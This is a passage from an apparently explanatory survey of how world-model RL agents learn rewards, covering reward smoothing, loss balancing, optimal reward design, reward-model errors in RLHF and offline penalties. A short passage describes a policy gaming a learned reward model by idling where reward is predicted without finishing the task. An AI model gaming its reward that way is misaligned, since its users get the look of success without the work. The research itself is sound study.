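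Smoothing changes the reward as well as making it easier to predict, so the improvement could partly come from learning with a different reward. This matters especially for TD-MPC, which also did better on Hand with smoothing, because its value function learns from the smoothed rewards too. The TD-MPC result therefore does not isolate the effect of better reward prediction.

Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in a test on RoboDesk by leaving the rewards unchanged and making half of the training sequences contain a sparse reward. The agent did better than ordinary DreamerV3 but learned more slowly than with smoothing. This suggests that the rarity of the rewards was part of the difficulty, although the rest of the world model was also trained more on the rewarded moments, which may explain some of the improvement. Enlarging the reward network from four layers of 768 units to six layers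 of 1,280 had almost no effect, so the network was probably not too small.

### Better detection and a lower score

The results differed on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 goals, such as collecting water or mining a diamond. With smoothing, the reward model detected rewards more accurately for 15 of the 19 goals that any agent reached, but two versions of smoothing that spread each reward forwards and backwards in time led to lower scores than ordinary DreamerV3.

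The accuracy measure may have hidden the reason, because it counted how often the model predicted at least half of the target reward at the right moment but not how often it predicted rewards that never came. Lee and colleagues suspected that these false rewards misled the agent, and tested three kinds of smoothing. Spreading each reward over later steps gave the best scores, spreading it in both directions gave the second best, and spreading it over earlier steps gave the worst. In the example episodes they plotted, the versions that spread rewards to earlier steps also predicted more false rewards.

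This result fits the bound on the agent's loss, which includes both overestimates in the states the agent visits and underestimates in the states it should visit. Smoothing in both directions made the model miss fewer rewards but also predict false ones, and on Crafter the false ones may have done more harm.

### When smoothing keeps the best policy

Smoothing does not change the ranking of policies if it preserves every episode's return. Delaying a reward lowers its discounted value, so the exact method divides the delayed part by γ once for each step of delay. Lee and colleagues' short code omits this correction, but at γ = 0.997 a four-step delay lowers a reward's value by only 1.2%.

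Lee and colleagues prove that smoothing that only delays rewards is a form of potential-based shaping, so the best policy under the smoothed rewards is also best under the original ones. The proof assumes that the state includes the recent past, because otherwise the agent could not tell whether a reward is for something it did a few steps ago.

Moving rewards to earlier steps is riskier because the reward at a step then depends on what the agent does next. Suppose that, in the recorded episodes, the loader nearly always drops its rocks once it is above the truck. The reward model learns to predict part of the reward as soon as the loader is in position. In imagined episodes, a policy can then collect that part by staying there, without ever dropping the rocks. Lee and colleagues show that complete episodes keep their original returns, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee that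 an agent with a learned reward model finds the best policy.

Smoothing can even change the return when a reward falls near the end of an episode, because the formula fills in the steps after the end with copies of the last reward. With equal weights over nine steps, a reward of 1 on the final step contributes 15/9, or about 1.67, to the smoothed return. This could matter in tasks where success ends the episode.

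### Predicting the sum of rewards

A model can also allow for uncertain reward timing without changing the recorded rewards. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu et al., 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which builds on an earlier agent, MuZero. Both agents search through possible action sequences in a learned model that predicts rewards, values and the actions the agent will choose.

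Ye and colleagues give an example from Pong. If the player's paddle stays still while the ball flies past, the player will clearly lose a point, but the exact step is hard to predict. The search uses only the sum of rewards along a sequence, so EfficientZero predicts that sum directly. A recurrent network takes in the imagined states one by one and updates the predicted sum at each step.

Suppose a reward of 1 arrives on the second of five steps. Ignoring discounting, the correct running sums are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. If the model predicts the reward one step late, only the second sum is wrong, and the squared error is 1. If it never predicts the reward, four sums are wrong, and the squared error is 4. Predicting the reward slightly late now gives a much smaller error than leaving it out.

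Ye and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 100,000 recorded steps of Pong. Predicting each reward separately gave a lower training error, but predicting the sum gave a much lower error on new data after five imagined steps. They concluded that the model that predicted rewards separately had overfitted.

They also tested the effect on scores in 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game. Removing the predicted sums lowered the mean score from 194% to 148% of human performance and the median from 109% to 55%. The benefit seemed to shrink later in training.

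EfficientZero's performance depended even more on comparing each predicted latent state with the encoding of the real next image during training. Without this comparison, the mean fell to 88% and the median to 34%. The model apparently learned too little about how the game works from rewards alone.

### One latent state for images and rewards

In Dreamer, the image predictor and the reward predictor both read the same latent state. Training adds their errors together:

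$$\mathcal L = w_o\mathcal L_o + w_r\mathcal L_r + w_d\mathcal L_d.$$

Here $\mathcal L_o$ is the image error, $\mathcal L_r$ the reward error and $\mathcal L_d$ the mismatch between predicted and actual latent states. The weights $w$ set how much each term counts. Changing the reward weight can therefore change the latent state and predicted transitions as well as the predicted rewards.

In a 2020 study, Babaeizadeh and colleagues tested the role of image prediction by having the latent model predict the whole image, only its centre, or no image at all. The model still received the whole image as input, so only the training signal changed. The more pixels the model had to predict, the higher it scored and the more steadily it learned. Shrinking the target image instead of cropping it gave similar results.

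This is better evidence that predicting images helps than the low scores of the study's reward-only model, because that model was also much smaller than the others. But it does not show that reward accuracy is unimportant, since predicting images may help partly by producing a latent state from which the model can predict rewards more accurately.

### Giving the reward more weight

A 64 × 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, while the reward is a single number. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reward loss in DreamerV2 was about a hundredth of the image loss. When the two losses are weighted equally, training can therefore favour predicting the background slightly better over capturing a small detail that determines the reward.

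One study trained DreamerV2 on three simulated robot tasks with reward weights of 1, 10 and 100, and the agents learned much faster when the weight was suitably higher. The study also trained models with different weights on the same 250,000 recorded steps of a task in which a robot has to pull up a lever. With a weight of 1, the model wrongly predicted that the lever would move with the robot's arm, and its reward predictions were also wrong. With a weight of 100, the model corrected this mistake.

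The false link between arm and lever is an error in transitions as well as rewards, so the experiment shows that learning more from rewards can improve the agent, but not that better reward predictions alone caused the improvement. It is still stronger evidence of a cause than the 2020 correlations, because the researchers changed the reward's influence directly and kept the network the same size.

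A weight of 100 may be too high for another task, so HarmonyDream adjusts the weights during training. For each loss, it minimises

$$\frac{\mathcal L_i}{\sigma_i} + \ln(1+\sigma_i),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is a number that the model learns and $1/\sigma_i$ is the resulting weight. If the average image loss is 1 and the average reward loss is 0.01, the weights settle at about 0.62 and 9.5. The image part of the total is then 6.5 times the reward part, instead of 100 times. Using plain ln σ in the formula would make the two parts equal, but it could also produce extremely large weights when a loss is close to zero.

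The method raised success rates or returns by 10 to 69 percentage points on the tasks with robots and distracting images. On two of the hardest robot tasks, it succeeded more than 75% of the time at pushing an object and more than 90% of the time at assembling parts, while ordinary DreamerV2 failed to learn a useful policy. The gains were small on the standard DeepMind Control tasks and on Crafter, where the important objects are easy to see.

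DreamerV2 still needed to learn from images when rewards were given more weight. The best results came from using both images and rewards. When Ma and colleagues removed the image loss entirely, DreamerV2 learned less efficiently and its results varied widely between runs.

### Why the 2020 correlations could still be weak

These experiments are compatible with the weak correlations found in 2020, partly because the tasks differ. The 2020 study used standard DeepMind Control tasks, a benchmark on which neither smoothing nor reweighting changed performance much. If agents already predict rewards well enough to choose good actions, reducing the error further has little effect on the score.

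Two of the seven tasks in the 2020 study, reacher and ball in cup, do have sparse rewards, but some agents scored close to the maximum of 1,000 on both. That is possible only if the reward continues at nearly every step after the agent succeeds. A model that predicts the start of a long run of rewards one step late still gets almost all of them right. In RoboDesk, by contrast, the reward for completing a stage arrives only once.

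Average errors can also hide the most damaging mistakes. In the corridor example, the model that missed the goal had a much smaller error but led the agent to the wrong choice.

The online part of the 2020 study varied network size, while Lee and colleagues and Ma and colleagues changed how the model learned from rewards. Their results show that reward learning can limit an agent, but they do not show that agents with lower reward error will always score higher.

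### How newer world models handle rewards

DreamerV3 still has an imbalance between its image and reward losses. It predicts rewards as probabilities over bins, which makes the reward loss larger than in DreamerV2. But Ma and colleagues found that the reward loss was still much smaller than the image loss, and about a hundredth of its size on a set of visually complex robot tasks.

Balancing the losses has also helped newer designs. In *Enhancing Memory and Imagination Consistency in Diffusion-based World Models*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied HarmonyDream's approach to EDELINE, a world model that generates images by gradually removing noise. EDELINE predicts images and rewards from a shared memory of past events, whereas its predecessor, DIAMOND, uses a separate network for rewards. The researchers report that balancing raised EDELINE's mean score on the same 26 Atari games from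 167% to 187% of human performance, and DreamerV3's from 112% to 138%.

*Simulus* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) predicts the size of a reward as probabilities over a set of bins, as DreamerV3 does, but its training spreads each target over neighbouring bins. This makes the model less sensitive to small differences in reward size, while DreamSmooth makes it less sensitive to timing.

Uncertain timing can still cause reward prediction errors in Simulus. It uses a similar design for rewards and values, and its value formula averages the bins on a logarithmic scale before converting the result back. If the reward predictor does the same, a one-in-ten chance of a reward of 300 becomes a prediction of about 0.77, when the true average is 30. The effect is much smaller for a reward of 1, where the prediction is 0.07 instead of 0.1.

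Cohen and colleagues found that removing the bins reduced performance on eight Atari games and eight DeepMind Control tasks. The change affected both rewards and values, so the test does not show how much of the benefit came from better reward predictions. Removing the bonus for exploring uncertain states reduced performance more.

Some robot systems keep the reward model separate from the world model. *WoVR* (2026) describes a small network that estimates from each predicted image whether the robot has completed its task. A second, larger model takes four images and a description of the task, and classifies the robot's progress into one of 11 levels. Its training data contain a more even mix of these levels, which addresses the shortage of examples that Lee and colleagues found in RoboDesk. Separate training also prevents the image loss from outweighing the reward loss, but the reward model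 still depends on the predicted images. If the world model wrongly predicts an image of a completed task, the reward model may classify that image correctly and still give a false reward.

### Do agents still need to predict images?

Several agents from 2026 match or beat Dreamer without reconstructing images. Most replace the pixels with another detailed target, so they do not show that rewards alone are enough.

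In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) trained a version of DreamerV3 to predict an encoded summary of the next image instead of its pixels. They tested it on Crafter, using a score that gives extra credit for rarely reached goals.

| Version | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3, published result | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
| Dreamer-CDP, with rewards not shaping the latent state | 12.7% |
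| Dreamer-CDP, without predicting the summary of the next image | 3.2% |

The difference between DreamerV3 and Dreamer-CDP is not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and Dreamer-CDP collected less total reward (9.8 against 11.7). But the other two rows help separate the training signals from rewards and images. Both signals were useful, and the one from images mattered more. In the 12.7% version, the model still learned to predict rewards, but errors in those predictions no longer changed the latent state. Removing the prediction of the next image's summary hurt performance far more, even though the model could still learn from rewards.

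Other work suggests the same. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) replaces DreamerV3's image reconstruction with a loss that matches the latent state to an encoding of the image and discourages repeated information. It changes nothing else and reports better computational efficiency and robustness. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) reports that predicting the encoding of the next image improves results on memory and navigation tasks and gives results similar to those of strong competitors on the DeepMind Control Suite.

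These agents show that a world model does not have to predict pixels. But they support the broader conclusion of the 2020 cropping experiment that a model learns more from a detailed target than from rewards alone.

MuZero shows that an agent can succeed without any image target if it has enough data. It reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by learning from rewards, values and its own search results. However, Ye and colleagues found that when agents had only two hours of play per Atari game, MuZero's mean score was 56% of human performance, compared with 194% for EfficientZero.

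*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines MuZero agents trained on cart-pole, a lunar landing task and the Atari game Breakout. The model became less accurate at predicting a policy's rewards as that policy moved further from the ones that had gathered the training data, which limited how much planning could improve the agent. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its search favours actions to which its policy network already assigns high probability, and the model tends to be more accurate for those actions.

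A world model that predicts images can also be a poor simulator. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) stopped updating the world models of five trained agents and trained a new policy inside each one. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, the new policies did much worse than the original agents. The original DreamerV3 agent scored −5.5, while the policy trained in its world model scored −20.9. For another agent, STORM, the scores were 18.7 and −21.

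In the imagined games, the ball sometimes disappeared, changed direction for no reason or bounced incorrectly. The ball covers only a few pixels, so a model can predict nearly the whole screen correctly and still get the ball wrong, even though the ball determines who scores. This mistake barely raises the average image error, just as missing a sparse reward barely raises the average reward error.

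Lu and colleagues then trained the five models on the same recorded games, with and without an extra loss for errors around the ball. For four of the models, the extra loss raised the scores of new policies trained on the models' images by 5.8 to 12 points. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the weight of the extra loss by comparing scores on the same task. All the policies remained far from a perfect score. STORM's model showed no improvement, because its main fault was that the imagined paddle did not respond properly to the agent's actions.

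## Why an altered reward can help a limited planner or learner

If an agent has an exact model and always finds the policy with the highest predicted return, no other reward can lead it to a better policy than the true reward does. This guarantee doesn't extend to practical agents, which look only a few steps ahead, try a small sample of action sequences, or improve a policy in small steps. An altered reward can make up for some of these limits, even though a test of reward accuracy would count the alteration as an error.

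### A perfect simulator that scored below learned models

Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2020) also ran their planner with the real simulator instead of a learned model, so every predicted state and reward was correct. They used the same search as for the other agents, with a lookahead of 48 steps and 128 action sequences per round.

| Task | Score with the true simulator | Scores of the five learned models, online |
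|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 85 | 480–801 |
| Cart-pole balance | 595 | 317–849 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 394 | 215–398 |
| Finger spin | 556 | 77–355 |
| Cheetah run | 671 | 102–447 |
| Walker walk | 926 | 156–645 |
| Ball in cup | 957 | 43–711 |

The simulator gave clearly better results on four tasks and about the same result as the best learned model on swing-up. On cart-pole balance, one learned model scored far higher than the simulator and the other four scored lower. On the reacher, all five learned models did much better than the simulator, including the small one that predicts only rewards.

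Babaeizadeh and colleagues say these results suggest no clear relation between prediction accuracy and performance. They also point out that planning with the simulator is not necessarily optimal, because the search is short and the reacher's reward is sparse and can be far away. If none of the 128 sequences reaches the target within 48 steps, they all have a total reward of zero. The planner then keeps an arbitrary 12 of them, and its next action is unrelated to the target.

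Learned models may have avoided this problem by blurring the reward. A network that cannot determine from a small image whether the arm's tip is just inside or just outside the target will tend to predict an intermediate reward near the edge. Sequences that bring the tip close to the target then score higher, and the planner can use these small differences to guide the tip towards the target. Smoothing rewards over earlier steps could help a short search in a similar way.

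This explanation is an inference that the study does not test. A direct test would blur the simulator's own reward around the target and rerun the same planner. The explanation fits the reacher better than cart-pole balance, where the reward is not sparse. The planner can still do well with a sparse reward, as it did on ball in cup, where it scored 957 with the simulator.

### Shaping that makes one step of planning enough

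In the corridor task, an agent can stay in a room for a reward of 0.1 per step, or walk for ten steps without reward to a goal that gives 1 per step. A planner that looks one step ahead compares 0.1 for staying with 0 for walking, so it stays. With γ = 0.99, it must look at least 12 steps ahead for walking to have the higher total discounted reward.

Potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged, can remove this limit. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that any policy can get from state s, and use it as the potential:

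$$\tilde r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

The expected value of the first two terms is the return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, which is usually written $Q^*(s,a)$. The expected shaped reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r(s,a,s')] = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

The shaped reward is zero for the best action and negative for every other action. A planner that looks only one step ahead and picks the action with the highest shaped reward therefore acts optimally.

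In the corridor task, $V^*$ is 90.4 in the room and 91.4 after one step towards the goal. The shaped reward for walking is 0.99 × 91.4 − 90.4, which is zero up to rounding. The shaped reward for staying is 0.1 + 0.99 × 90.4 − 90.4, or about −0.80, so the one-step planner now leaves the room.

The shaped reward predicts the true reward very poorly. It is wrong by 0.90 at every step in the room, so its mean squared error is about 0.82 on a record gathered almost entirely there. The model that predicted zero at the goal had an error of only 0.001, but even an unlimited planner using it stayed in the room.

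For a planner that looks H steps ahead, the added terms cancel along the way and leave

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\tilde r_t = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H V^*(s_H) - V^*(s_0).$$

The last term is the same for every plan, so shaping is equivalent to adding an estimate of the future return at the end of each plan. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) proved this for any potential. Chess programs have long used such estimates to judge positions at the end of a search, and TD-MPC uses one when it adds Q to a short sum of predicted rewards.

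An agent that knew $V^*$ would hardly need to plan. In practice it has to use an estimate, which can be rough where the action gap is large. If the estimate's error is at most δ in every state, the one-step planner can choose the worse of two actions only when their values differ by at most 2γδ.

### Planners that also make sampling errors

Even a perfect $V^*$ corrects only for what happens after the planner's search ends. Many planners also make errors within the search, because they estimate each action's value from a few random samples. At each step of the search, such a planner uses the highest of several noisy estimates, and that estimate tends to be too high. A deeper search has more steps where this can happen.

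Sorg and colleagues tested whether other changes to the reward could offset these errors. Their planners had to cross a five-by-five maze with eight pits. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and falling into a pit sent the agent back to the start. Each move had a 20% chance of failing, which usually sent the agent sideways.

One planner sampled two possible outcomes for each action. With $V^*$ as its estimate of later returns, it did worse looking three steps ahead than one. Another planner searched using 100 sampled paths in a maze where moves never failed. Learned estimates of later returns helped it less at a search depth of 15 than at a depth of 5.

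More general rewards, which could take any value for each combination of state, action and next state, brought both planners close to optimal behaviour at every depth tested. These rewards could penalise a route for the squares it crossed, whereas a potential changes a route's total reward only according to where the route starts and ends. For example, a penalty for moving next to a pit can correct a planner that has sampled too few falls into it.

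### Choosing a reward to suit the agent

The search for the most useful reward is called the optimal reward problem. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define it with two separate roles for reward. One reward guides the agent and the other judges the result. For a given agent and set of candidate rewards $\mathcal R$, the optimal reward is

$$r^* = \arg\max_{\tilde r\in\mathcal R}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{true return when the agent is trained on } \tilde r\,\big].$$

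If the candidates include the true reward, the best one does at least as well as the true reward, but the definition alone does not show that any candidate does better.

Singh and colleagues found such a candidate in a small grid world where food is hidden in two boxes. The true reward counts only meals. The best of 54,000 candidates also gave the agent a bonus for opening a box, which it must do before it can eat. The bonus was most useful when the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life, because an agent with the bonus learned to find and open them before the food appeared.

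Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how the benefit depends on the agent's limits. Their agent moves through a grid with three dead-end corridors. When it eats the worm at the end of one corridor, a new worm appears in one of the other two. The true reward is 1 for each worm. The altered reward adds a bonus for actions the agent has not taken recently in its current location.

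In one experiment, the agent could always see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reaching the worm required up to eight steps of lookahead. With no lookahead, the agent acted at random regardless of its reward. With eight or more steps, the true reward led to optimal behaviour, so no altered reward could improve on it. At intermediate depths, the bonus helped a lot, sometimes at least as much as two more steps of lookahead. With the bonus, an agent too far from the worm to plan a route to it searched the corridors systematically instead of wandering.

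In another experiment, the agent could plan to any depth, but it could see the worm only when standing on the same square and could not remember which corridors it had just checked. Each agent ran for 200,000 steps.

| Agent | True reward per step | Worms eaten in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Acting at random | 0.0060 | about 1,200 |
| Trained on the best altered reward | 0.0745 | about 14,900 |
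| With memory of the corridors it has checked | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The agent with the true reward did far worse than chance. A new worm never appears where the agent has just eaten, so this agent probably kept waiting where it had eaten before. The best altered reward weighted the bonus at 0.989 and eating at 0.147. Because the worm keeps moving and the agent has to keep searching, this bonus never fades, unlike exploration bonuses that shrink as an agent collects data.

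A third experiment changed the reward to make up for a faulty world model. The agent had to cross a grid with a dark room covering two squares that it could not tell apart. With the true reward, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting sometimes to come out on the other, and earned 0.0138 per step. The altered reward included a penalty for states where the model's predictions were poor, so the agent walked around the room and earned 0.0895 per step. The most an agent could earn while avoiding the room was 0.0903.

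The altered reward also helped in a task it was not chosen for. Sorg and colleagues reused the best weights from the dark room in a different grid, where a fan blew the agent away from the worm. The agent earned 0.0782 per step, compared with 0.0806 with weights chosen for that grid and 0.0335 with the true reward.

These experiments show that a large departure from the true reward can help a limited agent, but they don't show that ordinary prediction errors will. The researchers chose the form of each bonus to address a known limit and tuned its weight by measuring the true return. An error from a small network or too little data could help only by chance, as the blurred reward may have done on the reacher.

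Later methods adjust the reward gradually instead of searching over thousands of candidates. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) introduced a way for an agent to improve its internal reward while it acts. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) extended the approach to agents that improve a policy directly in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*. They argue that all practical agents are limited in computation, representation or data. Sorg and colleagues had conjectured in their work on limited agents that an agent without such limits would gain nothing from an altered reward. If so, the benefit should shrink as planners improve.

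### How a gradient learner gets stuck on a mediocre option

An agent can also be limited by how it learns. Policy-gradient methods start with a policy that gives each option some probability, then repeatedly adjust those probabilities to raise the average reward. They do not compare all options and choose the best, so the order in which options gain probability matters.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed this process for a softmax policy. Such a policy gives each option y an adjustable score, called a logit, and makes the option's probability π(y) proportional to the exponential of that score. In the simplest case, where learning about one option does not directly change the score of another, each score changes at the rate

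$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where V is the policy's current average reward. The difference r(y) − V is called the advantage. An option's score therefore grows in proportion to how likely the option already is, as well as how much better it is than average. A likely option that is slightly above average can grow faster than an unlikely one that is much better.

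Suppose a policy chooses between a best option with a reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8 and a bad one with −1. It initially chooses them with probabilities of 1%, 50% and 49%, so its average reward is −0.08. The altered reward differs from the true one only in giving the mediocre option −1, which lowers the starting average to −0.98.

| Option | Starting probability | True reward | Growth of score, true reward | Growth of score, altered reward |
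|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.440 | −0.010 |
| Bad | 0.49 | −1 | −0.451 | −0.010 |

With the true reward, the mediocre option's score at first grows about 40 times as fast as the best option's. The mediocre option soon takes nearly all the probability, and the best option's probability falls from 1% to about 0.03%. Learning then almost stops, because the average reward is close to 0.8 and the only better option is hardly ever chosen. According to the equation, the best option reaches a probability of 95% about 17,000 units of training time after the start.

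With the altered reward, only the best option's score grows, and it reaches 95% after about 44 units. The altered reward is wrong by 1.8 on the option the policy chooses most often at the start, which gives an initial mean squared error of 1.62. The final policy is the same because the error lowers the reward of an option the best policy never chooses. An agent that picked the option with the highest reward would gain nothing from the alteration.

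The delay depends strongly on how rare the best option is at first. If its starting probability is 0.1% instead of 1%, the time needed rises about a hundredfold with the true reward but only about eightfold with the altered reward. Shang and colleagues proved that, under conditions on the rewards and starting probabilities, the difference between the two times can be made arbitrarily large by making the best option rare enough.

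### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to sort reward errors by their effect on learning:

- A harmful error gives a bad option too high a reward. If the reward is higher than the best option's, the policy can settle on the bad option for good. If it is only above average, it can still delay learning when the bad option is likely at the start.
- A benign error has little effect. One kind gives an option the wrong reward but keeps it below the policy's starting average, so the option generally gains no probability. Another kind affects only options that the starting policy almost never chooses.
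- A beneficial error gives a low reward to a mediocre option that is more likely at the start than the best one.

An error of the first benign kind is harmful if it affects the best option, because the reward then gives the policy no incentive to choose it. The second kind is safe only for a limited amount of training. In the theorem, the highest starting probability allowed for the affected options shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 for each unit of training time, when each option's feature vector has length 1. This is a worst-case condition, but it means the theorem gives little assurance about errors on rare options over a long training run.

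The theory covers only a single input, such as one prompt, and a linear softmax policy instead of a neural network. It also assumes that the learner knows the exact gradient, although small experiments with sampled gradients showed similar trends. None of the analysis involves a world model or a sequence of decisions.

The result about mediocre options also depends on how much the options have in common. In the simplest case, they share nothing. If learning to choose the mediocre option makes the best option less likely, the delay is even longer, and the policy may never reach the best one. If the two are similar, learning the mediocre option can also make the best one more likely. If they are very similar, the policy may find the best one only if the mediocre one is rewarded. In cart-pole swing-up, for instance, raising the pole halfway is mediocre, but much of what the agent learns by doing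 so may help it raise the pole fully.

### Tests on language models

Shang and colleagues tested the theory on four small language models with one to three billion parameters. They trained each model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on preferences between answers scores the language model's output. They repeated the training with 13 reward models and used another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, which let them measure the errors and the real improvement.

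The standard test of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, or how often it gives the preferred answer the highest score. Shang and colleagues changed this test so that a wrong ranking does not count if the wrongly favoured answers still score below the language model's current average. According to the theory, such answers should not become more likely. The changed test was usually better than ranking accuracy at predicting which reward models would improve a language model most.

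The improvement was modest. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4 for every version of the measure, and some correlations were negative. Giving less weight to errors on unlikely answers did not consistently help. The theory therefore explains only part of why an accurate reward model can produce a poor result.

In a more direct experiment on partial credit, the researchers gave the language model Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two added requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. The true goal was to meet both. One reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

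When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one. Answers that met the easy requirement were common and earned an above-average reward, like the mediocre option in the example. The all-or-nothing reward could teach the model to meet both. When the two requirements were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

Partial credit sometimes helps, though, because the model cannot learn from an all-or-nothing reward until it gets an answer completely right. Shang and colleagues found cases with two requirements, one much easier than the other, where the model learned both quickly with partial credit and failed without it. They also cite work in which the model gave almost no fully correct answers at first, and starting with partial credit before switching to all-or-nothing rewards gave better results than using all-or-nothing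 rewards throughout.

A 2010 experiment by Sorg and colleagues also supports giving partial credit. In the acrobot task, a limited agent had to swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line, and the true reward was −1 for every step until it succeeded. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped at every level of detail in the agent's value function except the coarsest. Raising the tip partway is a natural step towards raising it fully, but a language model that meets one of two unrelated requirements may be no closer to meeting the other.

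### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A gradient learner can also make slow progress because the rewards of its likely options are too similar. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this problem in RLHF. They measured the reward variance, which is the variance of the rewards that a reward model gives to answers drawn from the language model:

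$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big].$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two randomly drawn answers. A reward model that gives two equally likely answers 0.51 and 0.49 ranks them as accurately as one that gives them 1 and 0. But its reward variance is 0.0001 instead of 0.25, so it provides a much weaker signal for the gradient.

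Razin and colleagues proved that the training time needed for a fixed gain in reward is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum tenfold. They also proved that, for a simple policy with a separate score for every answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a much higher reward than all the others, which is enough for the policy to learn it.

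Multiplying every reward by ten raises the variance a hundredfold without making the reward more informative, so the researchers put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them in experiments. They again used a separate reward model as the true reward. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several learned reward models, the true reward, and a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but moved the rewards closer together.

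| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True ranking, rewards closer together | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the version with the rewards closer together raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward model increased the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. This advantage did not last with longer training, as the gains from learned reward models levelled off earlier than those from the true reward and could reverse.

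After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the language model's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with the gain.

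High variance is also not enough on its own. In a further experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own reward for every language model, but the true reward did not rise correspondingly because that reward model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between language models, because a reward model can give clearly different rewards to one language model's likely answers but similar rewards to another's.

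The variance at the start of training also doesn't explain why scoring a mediocre option low helps. In the three-option example, the starting variance is 0.81 under the true reward and 0.04 under the altered reward, yet the policy learns far faster with the altered reward. The true reward's variance falls sharply later, once the policy almost always chooses the mediocre option. Shang and colleagues note the same pattern in their theorem.

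The effect of low variance depends on how the agent uses the rewards. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for a method that draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, because only the order of the rewards matters. Similarly, dividing every predicted reward by 100 would not change which action sequences PlaNet's search keeps, but a policy trained by gradient ascent with a fixed learning rate could learn much more slowly from the smaller rewards.

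## Learning from fixed data with wrong rewards

An offline agent cannot visit a state to check its reward, so it cannot correct an overestimate. Many offline methods therefore deliberately lower predicted rewards where data are scarce. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that, because of this caution, agents trained on meaningless or even reversed rewards sometimes did as well as agents trained on the true reward.

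### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Optimism can help online agents explore, but the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an optimistic offline agent would confidently choose actions about which the dataset contains little information, and fail once it had to act.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained several neural networks to predict the next state and the reward, each with an estimate of its own uncertainty. Their agent learns from imagined steps with the reward

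$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, u is the largest uncertainty that any of the networks reports, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the data for a cart-pole task come from a policy that earns 0.4 per step, and the reward model predicts 0.5 per step at the far end of the track, which the data don't cover. Let u be 0.02 in the familiar states and 0.3 at the end of the track. Subtracting λu with λ = 1 gives penalised rewards of 0.38 and 0.20, so the agent stays where it has data. With λ = 0.2, they are 0.396 and 0.44, so it heads for the end. The stronger penalty helps if the true reward there is zero, because the agent keeps earning 0.4 per step instead of nothing. But if the true reward is 0.9, the agent earns less than half of what it could have.

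The theory behind MOPO assumes that u is never smaller than the transition model's true error, and that λ is large enough to convert this error into lost return. Every policy's penalised return $\tilde J$ is then at most its true return J. If $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the total discounted uncertainty that policy π meets in the model, the penalised return is also at least $J(\pi) - 2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, because the model may underestimate the return by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$ and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. The agent chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalised return, so for any other policy π,

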